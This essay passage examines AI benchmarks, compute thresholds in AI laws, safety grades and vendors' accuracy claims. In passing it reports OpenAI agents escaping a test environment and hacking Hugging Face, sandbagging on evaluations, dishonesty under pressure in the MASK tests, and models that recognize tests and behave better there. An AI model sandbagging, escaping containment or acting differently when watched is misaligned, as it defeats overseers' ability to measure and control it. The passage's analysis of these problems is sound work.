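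The computer scientists at Waterloo also provide indirect evidence about consumers. If people in that field can choose a model without looking at a leaderboard, most consumers probably do too. Consumers could still pick up the idea that a certain chatbot is "the best" from a news story about its scores and forget the source.

Asking people why they chose their chatbot is not a good test of the comparison with megahertz, because someone who answers "it's the best" could be relying on a score, a friend or long experience. To look for the mistake that Intel found with the 386 and the 486, a survey would have to ask people to choose between two chatbots, one described as scoring higher on a well-known test and the other as doing better on the task they need. The survey would have to leave out brand names, since a preference for a familiar company could look like trust in its score.

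Users who start with the wrong model can switch easily, whereas someone who bought a slow computer in 1992 was stuck with it for years. A firm that wants to use a language model "needs an API key and a few lines of code", according to the journal version, which asator quotes in *KI ist anders*. A consumer can often just open another chatbot.

Users seem to switch between models. None of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had existed in February. Aubakirova and colleagues found that even the most loyal groups of new users, those who started with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 or Claude Sonnet 4 in May, had shrunk to about 40 percent of their original size by the fifth month. Some people who left DeepSeek's models later came back, perhaps after trying the alternatives. Switching makes a bad choice less harmful, but it doesn't prove that people are choosing well, because each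 new model also arrives with new headline scores.

A short trial is also less informative than it feels. Suppose one model succeeds at 80 percent of a user's tasks and another at 70 percent, and the user tries each on 20 tasks. If the results are independent, the better model will score higher about 70 percent of the time and the worse one about 18 percent, with ties otherwise. With 200 tasks each, the better model would score higher about 99 percent of the time. Few consumers will run 200 tests, but a company with saved customer questions could do so in an afternoon.

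The calculation also depends on users being able to tell when a model has succeeded. This is easy for a program that must run or a letter that must sound right, but much harder for a legal or medical question, because people who need to ask one may not know enough to reliably spot a wrong answer.

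## Regulators, training compute and safety scores, 2023 to 2026

A company can test an AI model before choosing it. A government that wants to examine risky models before their release has to decide which ones to examine while some are still in training. Since 2023, lawmakers have mostly decided by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate it from the model's size and the amount of text it learns from:

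training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Processing a token during training takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so training it took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

### Where the laws draw the line

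President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the US government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than that has "high impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act requires the European Commission to change the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. But the threshold was still 10^25 on July 27, 2026, after that month's amendments to the Act, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*.

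Compute is only one way for a model to come under these rules. The Commission can also classify a model because of its benchmark results, or designate one it considers equally capable or influential. The criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* begin with the number of parameters, the training data and compute, and the Act adds benchmark results and the number of users. A developer above the compute threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but must prove this to the Commission, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52*.

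California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. All developers above that threshold must report critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties, including publishing their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in 2025 with the same compute threshold as SB 1047, a bill he had vetoed a year earlier, arguing in part that a law aimed at only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".

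New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reports. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* compares these laws with California's. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, says that under this approach governments trust companies to manage their risks and disclose their evidence, but have the power to check. According to the report, one of the main decisions California still has to make is which companies to cover.

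A safety law can cover a developer without requiring it to report every failure to the state. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the incident was reportable in the EU, but that future ones may not be. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, the state announced next steps on mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

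### The case for a crude first filter

A developer knows roughly how much compute a model will use before training starts, because it has to reserve the chips. Measuring compute costs almost nothing, whereas a serious test of dangerous abilities takes experts, time and a working model. A compute threshold also exempts small developers. If an Nvidia H100 chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, far beyond a university laboratory's budget.

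*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends compute as a way to find models that might be risky. It argues that crossing a threshold should trigger notification and further scrutiny, such as model evaluations, and that the results should inform which safeguards a developer needs. It also recommends that regulators update the thresholds and supplement them with other measures.

Compute has another advantage over test scores. A company wants a high score when selling a model but may want a low one to avoid regulation. Developers can train a model to underperform on a test, a practice called sandbagging, but to use less compute they have to accept a weaker model or find a more efficient way to train it. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* lists sandbagging among the reasons for doubting evaluations. This warning matters for EU regulation because researchers at the Commission's own research center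 wrote the review, and they expect benchmarks to be of fundamental importance in classifying models under the AI Act.

The usual criticism is that compute measures what goes into a model and not what the model can do. Researchers often express the difference with a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how much a developer gets from each operation, much like instructions per cycle for a processor. If two models are trained with the same methods and similar data, the one trained with more compute will usually be more capable, but a smaller training run can produce the better model when the methods or years differ. The European Commission once told public buyers that clock rate alone was not enough to judge a computer, and it now relies on training compute, which has a similar weakness.

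The AI Act uses training compute only to decide which models get extra scrutiny. This is an easier job than choosing a product, which buyers did when they set a minimum clock rate in a tender. If a harmless model exceeds the compute threshold, the developer has some unnecessary work and can contest the classification. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, so a compute threshold works as a first filter only if few dangerous models fall below it.

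### Leading models below 10^26

California's threshold of 10^26 operations appears to miss some of the most capable models. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and gets feedback. A commenter noted that because the disclosure covered only "most" models, the largest ones, such as Claude Fable, may have used more.

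SB 53 still covers Anthropic as a company if it has trained even one model above the threshold of 10^26 operations. But the law requires a public report on each new frontier model, and a model trained below that threshold does not count as one, however well it performs. The EU's lower threshold would cover a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, for example.

The disclosure also weakens the claim that compute is easy to measure. The developer can measure it easily, but outsiders have to guess, and Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high. Anyone with a PC could check its clock rate, so compute is harder for outsiders to check than megahertz was.

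The same uncertainty affected an argument over a federal bill. Anthropic's draft, which circulated in Congress in October 2026, set the line at 10^25 FLOPs. David Sacks, a technology investor who had advised the Trump administration on AI, objected that this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks puts the leading models at about 10^27, a hundred times above the proposed line. That may be true of the very largest, but by Kaplan's account most of the year's Claude models were less than ten times above it, so a line at 10^26 would have missed them. Both sides have interests here, since Sacks invests in technology companies and Anthropic could afford compliance more easily than a start-up could.

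### Would another single number work better?

Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed that laboratories set common limits based partly on pretraining loss and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. Unlike compute, loss reflects better algorithms as well as larger training runs.

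Yet pretraining loss leaves out everything a model gains afterward. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives Kaplan's examples, with scores from Anthropic's internal capability index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The two companies measure loss on different data, and the index scores come from tests run under different settings, so small gaps mean little, but GPT-4.5 and o3 still rank in the opposite order to the one their losses suggest.

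METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated that the loss (prediction error) of OpenAI's models had been falling four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Measured capability did not speed up to match, and researchers disagree about why.

Kaplan warned that limiting pretraining alone would encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, which could create its own alignment risks. Chip designers responded similarly when the market rewarded clock rate, by changing whatever clock rate did not measure. Anthropic would instead combine tests of finished models with measures of how well the models can evade monitoring and how much of the work of building new models is done by AI. It would also give independent evaluators access to its internal processes. This approach describes the risk better but loses most of compute's appeal, because no one can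 make any of these assessments before a model exists.

### How fast a fixed line goes out of date

If algorithms improve, a fixed amount of compute produces a more capable model every year. Using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. At that rate, the time for a capability that needs 10^26 operations to need only 10^25 is

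12 × log(10) ÷ log(6) ≈ 15 months

If efficiency improved sixfold each year, a model just above California's threshold could have an equally capable successor at the EU's threshold 15 months later. After another 15 months, the same capability would need only 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds. If efficiency only tripled each year, each tenfold drop in compute would take about 25 months. The sixfold rate is also an average for general ability, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill could fall faster or more slowly.

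This drift is a reason to lower the threshold, but the falling price of computing is a reason to raise it, because more developers can afford a training run of any given size. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. Epoch AI similarly concluded that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. These forecasts may be too high if, as Kaplan wrote, outsiders have overestimated how much compute Anthropic used.

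Whether a law's training-compute threshold should rise or fall depends on the law's purpose. It should fall if legislators worry about a specific ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, because that ability is just as dangerous in the three-hundredth model that has it as in the first. It should rise if they want to watch the few most advanced systems because nobody yet knows what those can do.

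A relative threshold would suit the second purpose. Kumar and Manning considered one that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, and expected it to cover about 14 to 16 models a year. But a model that was no safer than before could then fall outside the rules because a competitor had completed a larger training run.

### Grades for safety

When lawmakers or buyers ask for evidence that a model is safe, people are again tempted to reduce the answer to one figure. MLCommons, an industry consortium that also runs speed tests for AI chips, launched a safety benchmark called AILuminate in December 2024. It sends a model about 12,000 hidden prompts in 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime, child sexual exploitation and self-harm. Other AI models judge whether each response breaks the rules, and the tested model gets one of five grades.

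| Grade | Share of responses that break the rules |
|---|---|
| Excellent | less than 0.1% |
| Very Good | less than half the reference system's share |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference system's share |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Poor | more than 3 times |

Only the top grade is tied to a fixed rate. "Good" means roughly as safe as the reference system, so a buyer learns little from it without knowing how safe that system is. If the reference system broke the rules in 2 percent of cases, "Good" would cover anything from 1 to 3 percent. Those rates would not apply to ordinary use, because nearly everyone asks a chatbot less dangerous questions than the ones in the test.

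An average can also hide failures that are rare overall but concentrated in one category. A hypothetical model that gives 10 bad responses to 12,000 prompts, split equally among 12 categories, has an overall failure rate of 0.08 percent, low enough for "Excellent". If all 10 were about self-harm, its failure rate in that category would be 1 percent, which would matter to a school choosing a chatbot for teenagers. A careful reader could find this in the results AILuminate reports by category, but not in an advertisement that showed only the grade. The overall rate also does not distinguish an insult from instructions for a weapon.

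The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit best known for its 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, gives letter grades to companies rather than models. Outside experts score each company in six areas, including how it assesses risks and how much it discloses, and the institute averages the scores on the American school scale, where an A is 4 points and a D is 1. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic got a C+ (2.67), OpenAI a C+ (2.31) and Google DeepMind a C (2.08). OpenAI's average was closer to Google DeepMind's than to Anthropic's, even though OpenAI and Anthropic got the same grade.

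No company got higher than a D for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The institute considers the risk of losing control of such AI extremely serious, yet a company could get a D in this area and still get a C+ overall. The choice of areas reflects the institute's priorities, and a company that thinks such AI is far off would choose differently. The grades may help put pressure on companies, but a hospital can't use them to choose the safest of one company's models, since all of that company's models have the same grade.

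### Safety benchmarks that measure general ability

A high safety score may show only that a model is capable. Ren and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safetywashing*, a study led by the non-profit Center for AI Safety. They calculated one capability score for each of several dozen models from its results on ordinary benchmarks, much as the composite capability indices are calculated. They then checked how closely scores on safety benchmarks correlated with it.

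Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgments, both had correlations of about 0.8 with general capability. Tests of bias and of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, had much weaker or negative correlations. "Safetywashing" means presenting higher scores on tests like TruthfulQA and ETHICS as progress on safety, when the developer may only have trained a more capable model.

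A benchmark can be useful despite a strong correlation. A person asking about medicine is better off with a model that doesn't repeat myths, whatever the reason. But a regulator learns little from such a score about whether a developer has put effort into safety, and the models with the best scores may also be the most able to do harm.

The same lead author later tried to measure honesty separately from accuracy. For the MASK benchmark (2025), Ren and colleagues first asked a model neutral questions to find out what it would normally answer, then pressured it to say something else, for instance by having it act as a company's spokesperson. A model counts as dishonest only if it contradicts its own earlier answer, so knowing more facts does not improve its score. Larger models were more accurate on this test but no more honest. This result supports the earlier criticism and also means test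 makers can avoid the problem if they design for it.

### How many clean trials a small number needs

Vendors sometimes advertise failure rates so low that almost no buyer could check them. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes patients' conditions for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000 and a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001 percent, according to Healthcare Dive. A hallucination is an incorrect or misleading output. The two figures are the same, because 0.001 percent is one in 100,000, but a hospital may have read them as two separate assurances.

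In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced that an investigation had found the figures "likely inaccurate". At least four major Texas hospitals were sending Pieces patient data in real time. Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that its rate was accurate. It signed a five-year agreement, which the state can end after one year, and told HIPAA Journal that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. No court ruled on the facts, so the case does not establish the true rate.

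Statistics can at least show how much evidence such a claim needs. If a system fails with probability *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce that record 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a company checks n summaries and finds no serious errors, the 95 percent upper limit on its rate of serious errors is about 3 ÷ n. With 1,000 summaries, it can claim a rate below 3 in 1,000. To claim a rate below 1 in 100,000, it needs 300,000 summaries. If it finds one serious error, the limit rises to about 4.7 ÷ n, and it needs about 474,000 summaries to make the same claim.

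Pieces had plenty of summaries. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* mentions more than 5.4 million. But checking them would be slow. If a clinician took five minutes to compare each summary with the patient's record, checking the required 300,000 would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. Software could do it faster but would miss some errors. If it caught only half of them, the number of clean trials required would double to 600,000.

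The trials also have to be independent and typical of real use. Testing 100 versions of each of 3,000 cases produces 300,000 results, but if the system handles every version of a case alike, they count as only 3,000 trials, and the limit is one in 1,000.

Even an accurate rate of one in 100,000 would mean up to 54 severe hallucinations in 5.4 million summaries. Whether that is acceptable depends on what counts as severe and whether a doctor would notice, neither of which can be determined from the advertised rate. The agreement required Pieces to state clearly what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. This requirement is modest, but a hospital could use a definition to run its own check, which it could not do with the rate alone.

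Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98 percent accurate. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that independent tests had found it right only 53 percent of the time on general text, barely better than guessing. The underlying model had been built to classify academic writing, but Workado also marketed it for blog posts and other ordinary text. The tool could therefore have been close to 98 percent accurate on academic essays, but that figure would have been useless to most customers.

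Showing that a tool is nowhere near 98 percent accurate takes far less work than testing the Pieces claim would. A tool that was 98 percent accurate would make about two mistakes in 100 texts, so a buyer who found 40 could be sure that the claim did not apply to those texts. Workado settled, and the FTC's final order that August barred it from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence. As with Pieces, no court decided whether the original claim was false. In both cases the authorities relied on general laws against deceptive advertising, which apply to a small vendor regardless of how much compute was used to train its model.

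### Models that recognize a test

All of these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way during a test as it does afterward. Unlike medicines, language models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, because test prompts often look artificial. Cars can do this only if the maker adds software for it, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines.

Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to identify which of 1,000 records of prompts and conversations came from tests and which came from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Because the researchers asked directly, the result does not show that a model would consider the question unprompted. In September 2025, however, Anthropic reported that Claude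 Sonnet 4.5 had remarked, without being asked, on being in a test in about 13 percent of the conversations in one set of automated safety checks. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to that recognition, bad behavior became more common in some cases.

Those models are more than a year old, and newer ones are probably better at recognizing tests. Even imperfect recognition can greatly lower the measured failure rate. Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 real conversations, but recognizes 80 percent of test conversations and behaves perfectly in those. In 10,000 trials, testers should see about 2 failures instead of 10, and they would report a rate of one in 5,000. More trials would make them more confident in the wrong rate. If the model recognized every test, even 300,000 clean trials would put no upper limit on how often it failed in real use.

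## What has been tried to make scores useful to non-experts

In the article it wrote with AMD for ITBusiness.ca in about 2002, IDC listed eleven things PC buyers should expect from a replacement for clock rate. One, that the measure should combine clock speed with efficiency, was close to AMD's own sales pitch. The other ten would suit almost any product, so they can also be used to test a current AI score. The table applies those ten to version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

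| What IDC wanted | Does the AI index have it? |
|---|---|
| A test of the whole system | Partly. Models get tools, but not the buyer's own software |
| Simplicity | Yes. There is one overall score |
| More detail for those who want it | Yes. Each test has its own score |
| A match to the buyer's use | Partly. A few fields, such as law and finance, have separate indexes |
| A consistent scale | No. The same Meta model scored 62 in September and 37 on version 5 |
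| Repeatable results | Partly. Outsiders can't fully rerun the private tests |
| Openness to scrutiny | Partly. The weights are public, but private tests carry 60 percent of the weight |
| Support from the whole industry | No. Epoch AI and Arena publish rival rankings |
| An independent administrator | Mostly. Artificial Analysis sells no models, but it sells subscriptions to AI labs |
| Regular updates | Yes. There were at least four versions in 2026 |

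No score could fully meet all ten, because some of them conflict. IDC wanted the tests to change as PCs changed while the measure buyers saw stayed the same. That requires converting scores between the old and new tests, and the result depends on which machines are used to set the conversion rate. Suppose one machine scores 60 on the old test and 10 on the new one, while another scores 84 and 12. A newer machine that scores 20 on the new test would get 120 on the old scale using the first machine's ratio and 140 using the second's.

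A single score also can't match every buyer's use. IDC's solution was to show novices one or a few numbers and let experts look further, but this leaves novices with the number that fits them least well. Industry support can also make a measure less independent, because companies are more willing to back one they can influence. AI tests face another conflict IDC did not foresee, between openness and protection from contamination.

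### Rules for publishing a score

SPEC has dealt with similar problems since it released its first processor benchmarks in 1989. It issues separate suites, each with a year in its name, rather than keeping one permanent scale. Its fair use rules forbid public comparisons between scores from different suites, except for historical comparisons that are clearly approximate. Under such a rule, an AI developer could not advertise a score from version 5 of an index beside one from version 4. SPEC retired its 2017 suites on November 17, 2026, and anyone who publishes a new result from them must now disclose that they are retired.

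SPEC (2026) released the replacement in May. It has 52 benchmarks drawn from 38 applications, including a chess engine and a Python interpreter. A tester runs each benchmark three times and takes the median, or runs it twice and takes the slower time. SPEC's run rules require a published result to include enough detail about the hardware, software and settings for someone else to reproduce it. Estimates must be labeled "est." or "estimated" beside the number, not in a footnote.

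SPEC's rules also require everything in the test to be generally available within three months. The experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that ranked near the top of Arena would not have qualified, because Meta released a different version. SPEC also separates "base" results, where a tester compiles all the programs in a suite with common settings, from optional "peak" results, where the tester can tune each program separately. It doesn't publish a peak result on its website without the base result. An AI developer could similarly report a model's score at a standard effort setting beside its score at the highest one.

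SPEC has no independent auditor. Its committee reviews results before they go on its website, and if a company publishes a result elsewhere, any SPEC member can demand the raw files, which must be available within ten working days. The eleven committee members that SPEC lists all sell processors, chip designs or computers. This resembles the arrangement behind SYSmark, but SPEC's committee includes several competing processor makers, and each has a reason to check the others' results.

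Their incentives did not prevent a large failure. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) reports that SPEC added a warning to results from an older Intel compiler in February 2024. SPEC had ruled that the compiler used advance knowledge of one benchmark to speed up that benchmark in a way that would help few other programs. Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks* put the number of affected results at more than 2,600.

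The benchmark was one of ten in its suite, and SPEC combines them with a geometric mean, as Intel did for iCOMP. If the compiler made that one program 50 percent faster, the overall score would rise by about 4 percent:

1.5^(1 ÷ 10) ≈ 1.04

ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* likewise estimated the total gain at below 10 percent. It compared a server tested with the old compiler to one with a newer, faster Intel chip and a newer compiler. The newer server was faster on nine of the ten programs and slower only on the one in question.

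Intel had already removed the optimization from its newer compiler by the time SPEC added the warning, and the ruling came too late for anyone who had bought a server because of those scores. But SPEC did identify the affected results, publish its reason and refuse new results that used the optimization. AI developers could adopt most of SPEC's rules, but a ban on tuning for the test would be harder to enforce. SPEC's members can get the same compiler and see what it does to a program, but outsiders can't inspect most AI models' training data.

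Good rules also do little for people who never see the results. By April 2026, SPEC's website had more than 51,000 results from its 2017 suites. These are useful to a company buying servers, but a person buying a laptop is unlikely to read any of them.

### Reporting standards for AI tests

Academic reviews have found that AI benchmarks often lack basic information. *BetterBench* (2024), led by Anka Reuel of Stanford, scored 24 benchmarks against 46 good practices. Most did not report statistical significance or make their results easy to replicate. MMLU came last, scoring about half as high as GPQA, although developers often advertise their results on the two side by side.

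*Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for construct validity, or how well a test measures what it is said to measure. Only 16 percent used statistical tests to compare models. Many were said to measure something abstract, such as reasoning, without a clear or agreed definition of it. Even a precise score is of little use if buyers and test makers define the ability differently.

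In January 2026, NIST, the US government's standards agency, announced voluntary draft guidance on these problems in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Under the guidance, evaluators should state what they want to measure and how people will use the result, report margins of error, and avoid claims that go beyond the test (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*).

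*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), shows why scores need margins of error. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95 percent interval for its accuracy on similar questions runs from 74 to 89 percent, so a rival that gets 87 may be no better. The post also recommends that evaluators disclose any relationship with the developer.

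The right margin of error depends on what the score is meant to measure. NIST's *New Report* distinguishes accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of questions like them. Using results from 22 models, it shows that two models can differ clearly on the benchmark's own questions but not on the wider set. A buyer usually needs to know accuracy on the wider set, because they will ask the model new questions.

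Even a well-estimated average doesn't show how consistently an AI agent succeeds. Suppose one agent always completes the same 70 percent of tasks and always fails the rest, while another has a 70 percent chance of completing any task each time it tries. Both average 70 percent. But if they attempt every task five times, the first succeeds all five times on 70 percent of them, and the second on only about 17 percent (0.7^5). The first agent is easier to manage because a company can learn which tasks not to give it.

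Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urged NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. The researchers had tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only slightly. They called their findings preliminary because they had used a limited set of benchmarks.

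In July 2026, government institutes from nine countries and the EU published further advice for outside evaluators, *Best Practice* (2026), through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Best Practice* advises evaluators to check whether a benchmark is saturated or contaminated, and whether it measures the ability they care about or only a related one. It also warns that automatic marking can push evaluators toward abilities that are easy for a machine to score. But it doesn't cover how to interpret the results, which is where non-experts need the most help.

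Few published results meet such standards so far. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) audited about 102,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. It found that 96.5 percent of model-benchmark-metric combinations lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result, and that 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one party. When several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5 percent threshold about half the time.

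Some of those differences may come from legitimate choices of settings, and the audit judged the results by the researchers' own list of required details. Most of the results also predate the government guidance, so the audit can't show whether the guidance will work. Nine months after NIST's draft, Artificial Analysis announced version 5 of its index without margins of error, which is not an encouraging early sign.

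Reuel and colleagues say that forms and checklists have been little used, partly because people have to re-enter the same information. Their system collects published information automatically and presents one version to researchers and another to policymakers. That could save a procurement officer some work, but it can't supply details that a developer never published, which was also a problem with the vendor FactSheets.

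### Who pays for independent tests

Diefendorff objected in 2000 that no business model could fund independent testing on the necessary scale. Getting access to the product is now easier, because an evaluator can buy access to a released AI model over the internet like any other customer. Several organizations have also found ways to pay for the other costs of testing, although most depend on money from companies with an interest in the results.

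SPEC charges new commercial customers $3,000 for its 2026 suites, and the companies that sell computers do most of the testing themselves. Artificial Analysis sells subscriptions, and Arena raised $100 million in 2025 from investors including a16z, which also backs OpenAI.

Epoch AI is a non-profit, but OpenAI paid for its FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of the problems and answers. Epoch AI did not disclose the funding until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test, and Epoch AI later said that it should have been more open. This does not prove that OpenAI's score was inflated, but it shows that a non-profit's test may still have ties to the companies it ranks.

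The best evidence that such arrangements matter comes from outside computing. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013) in which some factories were instead randomly assigned auditors paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements to check them. The randomly assigned auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

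The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of who paid. A bad reading in a factory audit can also bring a legal penalty, unlike a bad score on an AI benchmark. But a common fund and random repeat tests would be practical for AI, since any evaluator with the questions and access to the model can repeat a test.

Governments can also pay for testing. In 2026 NIST began a program that tests AI models on hidden data, starting with image analysis in three scientific and technical areas (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). The program reduces the risk of contamination without relying on a company to keep the questions secret, but it is of little use yet to someone choosing a chatbot.

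For consumers, the closest model is probably Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that buys the products it tests, accepts no advertising and gets much of its income from members. Its example weakens Diefendorff's objection for household products, though it tests far fewer combinations of hardware and software than an organization buying many computers might want. Keeping AI tests current would also cost more, because developers release and change models all year.

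### Labels and grades

Buyers can use a label without understanding the test behind it or looking for a score. Food labels have been studied more than most, including in real shops. Dubois, Albuquerque and colleagues (2021) tested four nutrition labels in 60 French supermarkets for ten weeks. Nutri-Score, which grades food from A to E on a colored scale, was the most effective. It raised purchases of the healthiest third of products in each category by 14 percent but did not reduce purchases of the others. The overall nutritional quality of the labeled food people bought improved by only 2.5 percent.

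The labels' effects in shops were, on average, 17 times smaller than in comparable laboratory studies. Shoppers who are hungry, hurried or loyal to a brand may ignore a label that laboratory participants notice immediately. An experiment that asks people to choose between two chatbots with different grades could likewise exaggerate the value of AI labels.

Labels can affect manufacturers more than shoppers. Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues (2019) combined the results of 60 studies of food labeling. Labels reduced people's calorie intake by about 7 percent. They also led manufacturers to cut the artificial trans fat in their products by 64 percent and the salt by 9 percent, which benefited even shoppers who ignored the labels.

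Prompting developers to improve their models is the most promising way for an AI label to help people with no time to compare them. Removing trans fat to get a better label improves the food, because trans fat is itself harmful. But an AI developer could get a better grade by training for the test, without making the model safer or more useful. The label would help only if the developer's easiest way to a better grade also improved the model for users.

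Grades also go out of date. The EU's energy label ran from A to G, and in 2006 about two thirds of the refrigerators and washing machines sold were class A. The EU later added A+, A++ and A+++, and by 2017 more than 90 percent of those sold were in these new classes. Appliances had become more efficient, partly because the EU banned the worst ones, and an A+, once the mark of an excellent refrigerator, now meant a poor one. In 2021 the EU began returning products to a stricter scale from A to G.

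AI models improve much faster than refrigerators, so a fixed grade would need frequent revision. AILuminate's middle grades, which compare a model with a reference system, can keep distinguishing between models if the benchmark's makers update that system. A buyer would then need to know the year a grade was given as well as the grade itself.

### Testing on the buyer's own cases

A company can avoid most of these problems by testing models on its own work. For example, a company choosing between two models could test both on 200 past customer questions with known answers.

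| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a general index | 65 | 58 |
| Cases solved | 150 (75%) | 156 (78%) |
| Price per case | $0.40 | $0.08 |
| Cost per solved case | $0.53 | $0.10 |

The last row is the cost of all 200 cases divided by the number solved, or $80 ÷ 150 for A and $16 ÷ 156 for B. Model B solved more cases despite its lower index score, but luck could explain a gap of 3 percentage points. If the company treats the results as two independent samples, the 95 percent margin of error on the gap is

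1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 200 + 0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.083

or about 8 points. Accuracy therefore does not separate the models.

The company can narrow the margin at no extra cost by comparing the results case by case. Both models answered the same questions, so an unusually hard batch would lower both scores and leave the gap much the same. Only the cases on which the models disagree affect the gap. Suppose both models solved 138 cases, A alone solved 12, B alone solved 18, and neither solved the remaining 32. The margin is then

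1.96 × √(12 + 18 − (18 − 12)² ÷ 200) ÷ 200 ≈ 0.054

or about 5 points. This method can sometimes separate two models even when their individual intervals overlap, as in the Canadian example. Here it does not. The data are compatible with anything from an 8-point lead for B to a 2-point lead for A. At the same rate of disagreement, it would take about 640 cases to reduce the margin to 3 points, compared with about 1,530 for two independent samples.

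The company can choose without settling which model is more accurate, though. Over 100 cases, A costs $32 more than B. Even at the end of the range most favorable to A, it would solve only about 2.4 more cases, so each extra solved case would cost nearly $14. Unless a solved case is worth that much, the company should choose B.

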